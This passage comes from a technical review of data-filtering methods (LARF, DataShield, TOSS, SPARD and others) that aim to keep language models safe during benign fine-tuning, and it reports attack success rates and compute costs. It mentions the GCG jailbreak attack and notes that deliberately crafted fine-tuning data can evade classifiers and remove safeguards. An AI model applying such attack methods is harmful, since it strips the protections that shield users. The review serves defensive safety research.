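LARF lowered the ASR by 9 to 30 points and beat the three earlier methods in every row. SEAL came second each time, usually within five points, so it is a stronger competitor than the faulty selection figures would suggest. But LARF did not make fine-tuning safe. After training on filtered Alpaca data, Llama 3.1 was still more than three times as likely to give a harmful answer as before any fine-tuning, and Llama 3 trained on filtered Dolly data answered most of the harmful requests.

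These tests lack a control with random removal, so part of the gain could come simply from training on less data. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) included this control in *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs*, which proposes a different filter from Zhang and colleagues' method of the same name. They removed 20% of the samples before fine-tuning four other models. On Dolly, with each method applied to the model that was to be fine-tuned, the ASRs on HEx-PHI were:

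| Model | No filter | Random removal | SEAL | Bi-Anchoring | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5% | 61.8% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.6% | 27.2% | 24.1% | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.1% | 42.3% | 26.2% | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.2% | 22.7% | 23.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |

Random removal alone lowered the ASR by 3 to 13 points here, and by 2 to 3 points on Alpaca. Some of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore be unrelated to LARF's ranking, but most of it probably comes from the ranking, since LARF beat random removal by 5.5 to 42 points in this table. When the ranking came from a different model, LARF did worse on HEx-PHI for all four models (28.1% for Phi-3-medium, for example) but still better than random removal.

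Wu and colleagues also measured how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers on ordinary tasks. LARF's win rate was exactly 0.3 points below that of random removal in all eight combinations of model and dataset. This gap would normally vary between separate fine-tuning runs, and the paper does not explain why it didn't. That weakens confidence in the win rates and in the paper's other figures.

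No experiment has isolated why filtering helped so much more on Alpaca and Dolly than on code, medicine and mathematics. The following explanations are inferences from differences between the studies:

- **Amount of training:** In their filtering tests, Li and colleagues applied LoRA only to two of the matrices in each attention module, those that determine which tokens attend to which. Zhang and colleagues applied it to all the main weight matrices of every layer. This gives training more ways to alter the model's refusals, and so leaves more damage for a filter to prevent.
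- **Type of data:** About 28% of Alpaca's answers are lists, compared with less than 1% in PubMedQA and MetaMath. If LARF mainly finds answers of that kind, there was little for it to remove from the medical and mathematical data. This explanation does not work for Magicoder, where lists are nearly as common as in Alpaca.
- **Measurement:** Li and colleagues counted only replies with the worst possible rating, while Zhang and colleagues counted every reply that Llama Guard labelled harmful. A broader definition can make both the damage and the improvement look larger.

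The tiny gains over random removal for the 32B and 70B models are probably due more to PubMedQA or the training settings than to model size, since the 27B Gemma model gained 26 points over random removal on Dolly.

### Computing time

Li and colleagues measured how long each method took to process Alpaca, which has about 52,000 samples, with Llama 3.1:

| Method | Time | Graphics processors | Memory per processor |
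|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.5 hours | 1 | 18.4 GB |
| Bi-Anchoring | 3 hours | 4 | 27.8 GB |
| GradSafe | 5.3 hours | 1 | 48 GB |
| SEAL | 6 hours | 8 | 36 GB |

Multiplying the time by the number of processors gives half a processor-hour for LARF, 5.3 for GradSafe, 12 for Bi-Anchoring and 48 for SEAL.

The paper gives these figures for filtering the dataset and does not specify whether they include the search for the safety-sensitive layer, though they probably do not. For a 32-layer model, the search adds 14,080 short replies if it covers every layer, as in the paper's pseudocode, or 9,240 if it starts at layer 11. The search runs only once per model.

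Wu and colleagues report 133 minutes for about 14,000 Dolly samples with the 27B Gemma model. That is roughly 16 times as long per sample, for a model a little over three times the size. Their measurement may include the layer search, which would explain part of the gap, but they do not report the times separately.

### Long answers, lists and the question of length

The samples that LARF flags tend to have long answers, often in the form of lists. Li and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring samples with the average for each dataset. For Llama 3, they found:

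| Dataset | Answer length in tokens: highest-scoring / average / lowest-scoring | Lists per 1,000 answers: highest-scoring / average / lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 354 / 138 / 47 | 516 / 276 / 4 |
| Dolly | 320 / 75 / 14 | 222 / 80 / 0 |
| Magicoder | 468 / 361 / 139 | 602 / 259 / 49 |
| MetaMath | 352 / 181 / 60 | 28 / 7 / 1 |
| PubMedQA | 93 / 54 / 29 | 3 / 1.5 / 0 |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern on all five datasets. With Llama 3.1, 872 of the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca answers were lists. Li and colleagues suggest that aligned models usually refuse harmful requests in a few words, and that training on long, point-by-point answers disrupts this behavior.

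Another possible explanation is that the score partly measures length, since the reference refusals are short. The results for PubMedQA and MetaMath are consistent with this, because the highest-scoring answers there are much longer than average, though hardly any are lists. Zhang and colleagues also found that their own filter flagged longer answers in Dolly, but that filter too relies on the contrast between harmful answers and refusals, so it could have the same bias.

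Answer length alone probably doesn't explain the rankings, because rankings from different layers led to quite different selections of Alpaca samples. If every ranking had depended only on length, the selections would have been nearly the same.

Very short answers can also weaken safety. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on groups of 100 random samples with answers of similar length. Answers of fewer than four tokens made the model exceptionally harmful on the one category of HEx-PHI they tested. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-token answers replied "Cocaine." Guan and colleagues point to the importance of a reply's first few tokens, as He and colleagues do for lists. Samples this short train only those tokens.

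A score that rises with length would tend to rate very short answers as safe, so LARF may miss short answers that weaken safety. However, the Dolly samples that LARF scored lowest for Llama 3 averaged only 14 tokens, and training on them made that model safer. Nobody has tested LARF specifically on answers of one to three tokens.

Fine-tuning a model on random samples whose answers are as long as those LARF selects would directly settle the question of length, but neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a control. If random Alpaca answers averaging 354 tokens also raised Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4 to about 52%, sorting the dataset by answer length would find damaging samples as effectively as LARF does, without using representations.

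## How LARF compares and combines with other defences

LARF filters the training data before fine-tuning starts, while other defences change the training or adjust the weights afterwards. Several newer data filters are designed to fix particular weaknesses of LARF.

### Acting during or after fine-tuning

A filter has to predict the damage that a sample will do, whereas a defence that acts during training can measure the damage as it happens. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alternate between ordinary training steps and safety corrections. After each step on the fine-tuning data, which produces the parameters $\theta^+$, the method measures the loss $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ on a batch of examples of safe behavior. If this loss is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, training continues as normal. Otherwise, the method makes the smallest change to the parameters that should bring the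 loss back to the threshold:

$$\theta^{\text{new}}=\theta^+-\frac{\ell_{\text{safe}}-\tau}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the safe loss. Suppose the loss is 0.9, the threshold is 0.8 and $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is 2. The method then subtracts $0.05\,g$, which lowers the loss by about $0.05\times 2=0.1$. A cap on the step size prevents very large corrections. A natural threshold is the original model's average loss on the safe examples.

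The choice of safe examples strongly affects the attack success rate (ASR). Chen and colleagues mixed openly harmful samples into the maths problems of GSM8K and varied how closely the safe examples resembled the fine-tuning data. The ASR was 68.8% with the least similar examples and 11.4% with fairly similar ones, but rose to 16.6% when the examples were so similar that they covered only a narrow range of risks. SPARD therefore selects safe examples that resemble the fine-tuning data but differ from one another.

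These corrections can counter damage from samples that no filter would have flagged, and the user keeps the whole dataset. But every fine-tuning run takes longer, because each training step needs another pass through the model, plus a gradient calculation whenever the loss is above the threshold. With batches of equal size, this could roughly double the computation. The user also needs control over the training procedure and a good set of safe examples.

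SafeLoRA, from 2024, modifies the model's weights, and Zhang and colleagues class it among the methods that restore safety after fine-tuning. According to Chen and colleagues, it projects the LoRA matrices of selected layers into a "safety-aligned subspace", so it keeps the part of each update that lies within certain directions and discards the rest. This kind of repair can help when the model is already fine-tuned and the training data is no longer available. However, the discarded part may include some of what the model learned for its task, and Chen and colleagues object that the method's structural constraints limit where it can be used.

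Lyu and colleagues intervene later still. They leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it when the model is in use.

### Measuring the shift towards compliance

Zhang and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant but no worse at recognising harmful requests. In the middle layers of Llama 3, they found the direction separating harmful from harmless requests to be almost at right angles to the one separating compliance from refusal. Their method, DataShield, therefore scores each sample only by how far its answer would move the model along the compliance-refusal direction.

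To find the compliance direction $v$, they take the average representation of 100 harmful answers, subtract the average for refusals of the same requests, and scale the result to length 1. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y'$, the compliance-shift score is

$$\text{CSS}(x)=\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v.$$

Here $h(y')$ is the average representation of the tokens in the training answer, and $h(y)$ is the same average for the answer the model would have given by itself. Unlike LARF, which measures only where a training answer lies between refusal and harmful compliance, this score also accounts for the model's own answer, so a training answer that the model would already have written scores zero.

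Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the method replaces $h(y)$ with the representation of the prompt's last token. Zhang and colleagues checked this shortcut by comparing average scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance across seven datasets, and found a correlation above 0.9 in all three models. This is a weak test, because the datasets included both accepting and refusing answers. A score could easily separate "Absolutely! I'd be delighted" from a refusal and still be poor at ranking thousands of ordinary compliant answers.

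The method also chooses its layer without LARF's list of 110 prompts. For each layer, it calculates the share of the variation along $v$ that is between harmful answers and refusals rather than within each group, and it picks the layer where this share is highest. It still needs the 100 reference pairs.

In the filtering tests, Zhang and colleagues' newer score led to a lower ASR than LARF in all 18 comparisons, by 4.9 percentage points on average. The differences ranged from 0.75 points, or three replies out of 400, to 14.5 points. The 18 comparisons come from only six pairs of fine-tuned models, each tested on three benchmarks, and the paper mentions no repeated runs of these tests. Still, the newer score did better for every pair, so it is probably somewhat better than LARF.

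LARF still sorts the data faster, taking 0.17 hours for 10,000 Alpaca samples with Llama 3, compared with 0.5 hours for the compliance-shift score. Filtering with the compliance-shift score may also make models less useful. On Dolly, it rated brainstorming and open-ended questions as risky much more often than classification or information extraction, so removing the highest-scoring samples changes the mix of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report the filtered models' safety but not their performance on ordinary tasks.

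### Scoring with several models

The unrelated DataShield of Wu and colleagues addresses LARF's reliance on a single model and on two average vectors. An average can hide that answers may resemble harmful compliance in several ways. The method therefore keeps 16 directions for harmful answers and 16 for refusals in each of three models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

For each model, it joins the last-token representations from three safety-sensitive layers into one vector $h$. It then finds the 16 directions that capture most of the harmful reference answers, which together form the unsafe subspace, and does the same for the refusals. If the columns of $U$ are the directions of a subspace, a sample's alignment with it is

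$$\phi(h,U)=\frac{\lVert UU^{\top}h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

The alignment is the share of the vector's squared length that lies within the subspace. For example, if the subspace were the floor of a room and $h$ were $(3,0,4)$, with the last number as its height, 9 of the squared length of 25 would lie along the floor, so the alignment would be 0.36. A sample's score is its alignment with the unsafe subspace minus its alignment with the safe one, averaged over the three models.

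Wu and colleagues chose the layers by rerunning LARF's scaling test with the same 110 prompts. Layer 13 again ranked first for Llama 3, and layer 18 for Qwen2.5. Their formula uses absolute differences, as MMSAFE's does, so that choice alone probably doesn't explain why MMSAFE's layers are earlier.

They then compared ways of scoring the samples. After filtering Dolly and fine-tuning, the ASRs on HEx-PHI were:

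| Model | No filter | Similarity to harmful answers only | Gap between average vectors | Gap between subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5% | 54.3% | 28.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.6% | 37.8% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.2% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 5.5% |

Comparing samples only with harmful answers was worse than using no filter for two of the models, which again shows that including refusals helps. The apparent advantage of subspaces over averages is harder to interpret, because the figures for average vectors are identical to those for LARF elsewhere in the paper and so probably come from the same runs. If so, the two columns also differ in the number of models and layers, and the table does not show how much the subspaces contribute.

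The same experiments show what happens when LARF scores the data with a different model from the one to be fine-tuned. These are average ASRs on Dolly, over four models and two benchmarks:

| Method | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| No filter | 51.0% |
| Random removal | 42.6% |
| LARF, scoring with another model | 26.0% |
| LARF, scoring with the model to be fine-tuned | 21.9% |
| DataShield (Wu and colleagues) | 14.2% |

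LARF thus loses about four points when another model scores the data, but keeps most of its advantage over random removal. Its results also depend on which model does the scoring. In a further test, its average ASR was 28.4% with Qwen2.5 and 31.6% with Mistral. DataShield did better than LARF without using the model to be fine-tuned. For Phi-3-medium, though, it led by only about one point when LARF used that model's own scores.

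Wu and colleagues describe the agreement between scoring models as limited. When two models each flagged the riskiest 20% of samples, their selections had an average overlap of 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly (samples flagged by both, divided by samples flagged by either). About 68% of one model's selection therefore also appeared in the other's on Alpaca, and about 59% on Dolly. Random selections would share 20%, so a good part of the signal seems to carry over between models.

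Preparing about 14,000 Dolly samples for the 27B Gemma model took 64 minutes with DataShield and 133 with LARF. DataShield was faster because it runs three small models instead of the large one. For an 8B model, LARF would run only one small model, so it might well be faster. But a company that fine-tunes several models on the same data can reuse DataShield's scores for all of them.

The method also helped on code, where Li and colleagues had seen little benefit from LARF. After fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 8 to 13 points lower than with random removal. On a maths dataset, the method had little damage to prevent, because three of the four models had an ASR below 3% even with random removal. These tests did not include LARF.

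### Removing parts of an answer

The filters described so far all discard whole samples, including any useful material in them. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from LARF's) proposes TOSS, which removes individual tokens from the training signal. The model still reads these tokens as context but is not trained to produce them.

TOSS first fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on harmful answers and one on good examples of the task. If $P_h$ and $P_u$ are the probabilities that the harmful and the useful copy assign to a token, its score is

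$$S=\log\frac{P_h}{P_u}.$$

A token with a probability of 0.4 in the harmful copy and 0.1 in the useful one scores $\log 4$, or about 1.4. TOSS ignores the 10% of tokens with the highest scores across the whole dataset, so it may ignore many tokens in one answer and none in another.

Li, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes a model most in the first few tokens of its replies, which fits the conjecture of He and colleagues. Ignoring the first five tokens of every training answer made the model safer but less useful, and some later tokens were also risky. Choosing tokens by score, as TOSS does, worked better. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4o rated replies from the model trained with TOSS above those from an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama 3 in 87.5% of cases, compared with 68.8% for SEAL. TOSS also did better than SEAL on ordinary tasks, with 68.4% against 57.4%.

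These tests used the same mixture of ordinary and harmful samples as SEAL's main tests and did not include LARF. Wu and colleagues compared TOSS and LARF on Dolly, scoring the data with the model to be fine-tuned. By the same average as in the table above, TOSS had an ASR of 25.4%, slightly worse than LARF's 21.9%. With another scoring model, TOSS's ASR was 44.9%, only slightly better than the 48.4% from ignoring text at random. One likely reason is that models split text into tokens differently, so a selection made for one model may not fit another. TOSS also took 675 minutes to prepare the data, about five times as long as LARF.

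Wu and colleagues offer a version of DataShield that avoids the token problem by splitting answers at spaces and punctuation. Each representation reflects the preceding text, so a harmful word can raise the scores of everything after it. The method therefore scores each segment by how much the risk rises within it. On Alpaca, this was slightly safer on average than removing whole samples, while on Dolly it was slightly less safe. Some of its choices are hard to understand. For example, in a sample that asks for the names of a venture capital firm's partners, it masked several of the surnames the model is supposed to learn.

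### Gradients for a million samples

SimpleLoRIF, the fast gradient method of Reddy and colleagues, calculates gradients only for the last four layers of a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, and stores 64 numbers for each weight matrix instead of 1,024. It processed the 939,343 samples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning collection, in about an hour, at about 115,000 samples per processor-hour. LARF processed Alpaca at a similar rate, 104,000 samples per processor-hour, while running a model more than ten times as large.

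SimpleLoRIF scores samples by how closely their gradients match those of 43,469 unsafe answers. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% and tested the fine-tuned models with GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimized string of text to each harmful request. The ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 11.7% to 7.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. With Bi-Anchoring, it fell only to 46.3% and 9.3%. They did not test LARF, and ASRs under such an attack are not comparable with those for plain requests.

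Removing more data did not always lower the ASR. For Llama 3.2 1B, the ASR was 38.0% without filtering, 30.3% after removing 20% of the data and 39.0% after removing 40%. This may be because Tulu 3 contains many refusals, and SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of the samples from the dataset's two main safety collections. One of the removed samples was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. LARF would probably give such a sample a low score because it also compares samples with refusals.

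Wu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with their DataShield. For Phi-3-medium, the ASR on HEx-PHI kept falling, from 28.7% after removing 10% of the samples to 5.8% after removing 80%. But they trained for one pass over the remaining samples, so removing more data also meant less training. Random removal also lowered the ASR, from 60.8% to 33.1%. The best amount to remove therefore depends on the dataset and the training schedule, and LARF users would have to find it by testing.

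### Limits of filtering

Li and colleagues tested LARF on ordinary datasets without planted harmful samples. Their results apply most directly to a company that trusts its data but worries about accidentally weakening its model's safety. A provider that fine-tunes models on customers' uploads faces a harder problem, since some customers may want to remove the model's safeguards. Deliberately crafted data may evade filters. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such data can evade two content classifiers.

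LARF also depends on its 100 reference pairs, and its closest successors depend on reference pairs of their own. Both versions of DataShield use 100 pairs, and Wu and colleagues draw theirs from the same source and categories as LARF. Using more models or directions may not help with a kind of harm missing from the references. Wu and colleagues note that unsafe behavior in law, medicine or finance may look different from what general safety benchmarks capture.

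LARF needs access to a model's internal representations and, for the layer search, its weights. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service has neither. The customer could score the data with an open model instead, but the tests of this approach fine-tuned only open models. Zhang and colleagues list filtering without access to the model's internals as an open problem.

A user could filter the data with LARF and then train with SPARD. The filter would remove some damaging samples with little compute, and SPARD's corrections could limit the damage from those the filter missed. Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues tested their filters without such a training method, so their results do not show how much the combination would add. The gain could be small if both defences mainly prevent the same damage.
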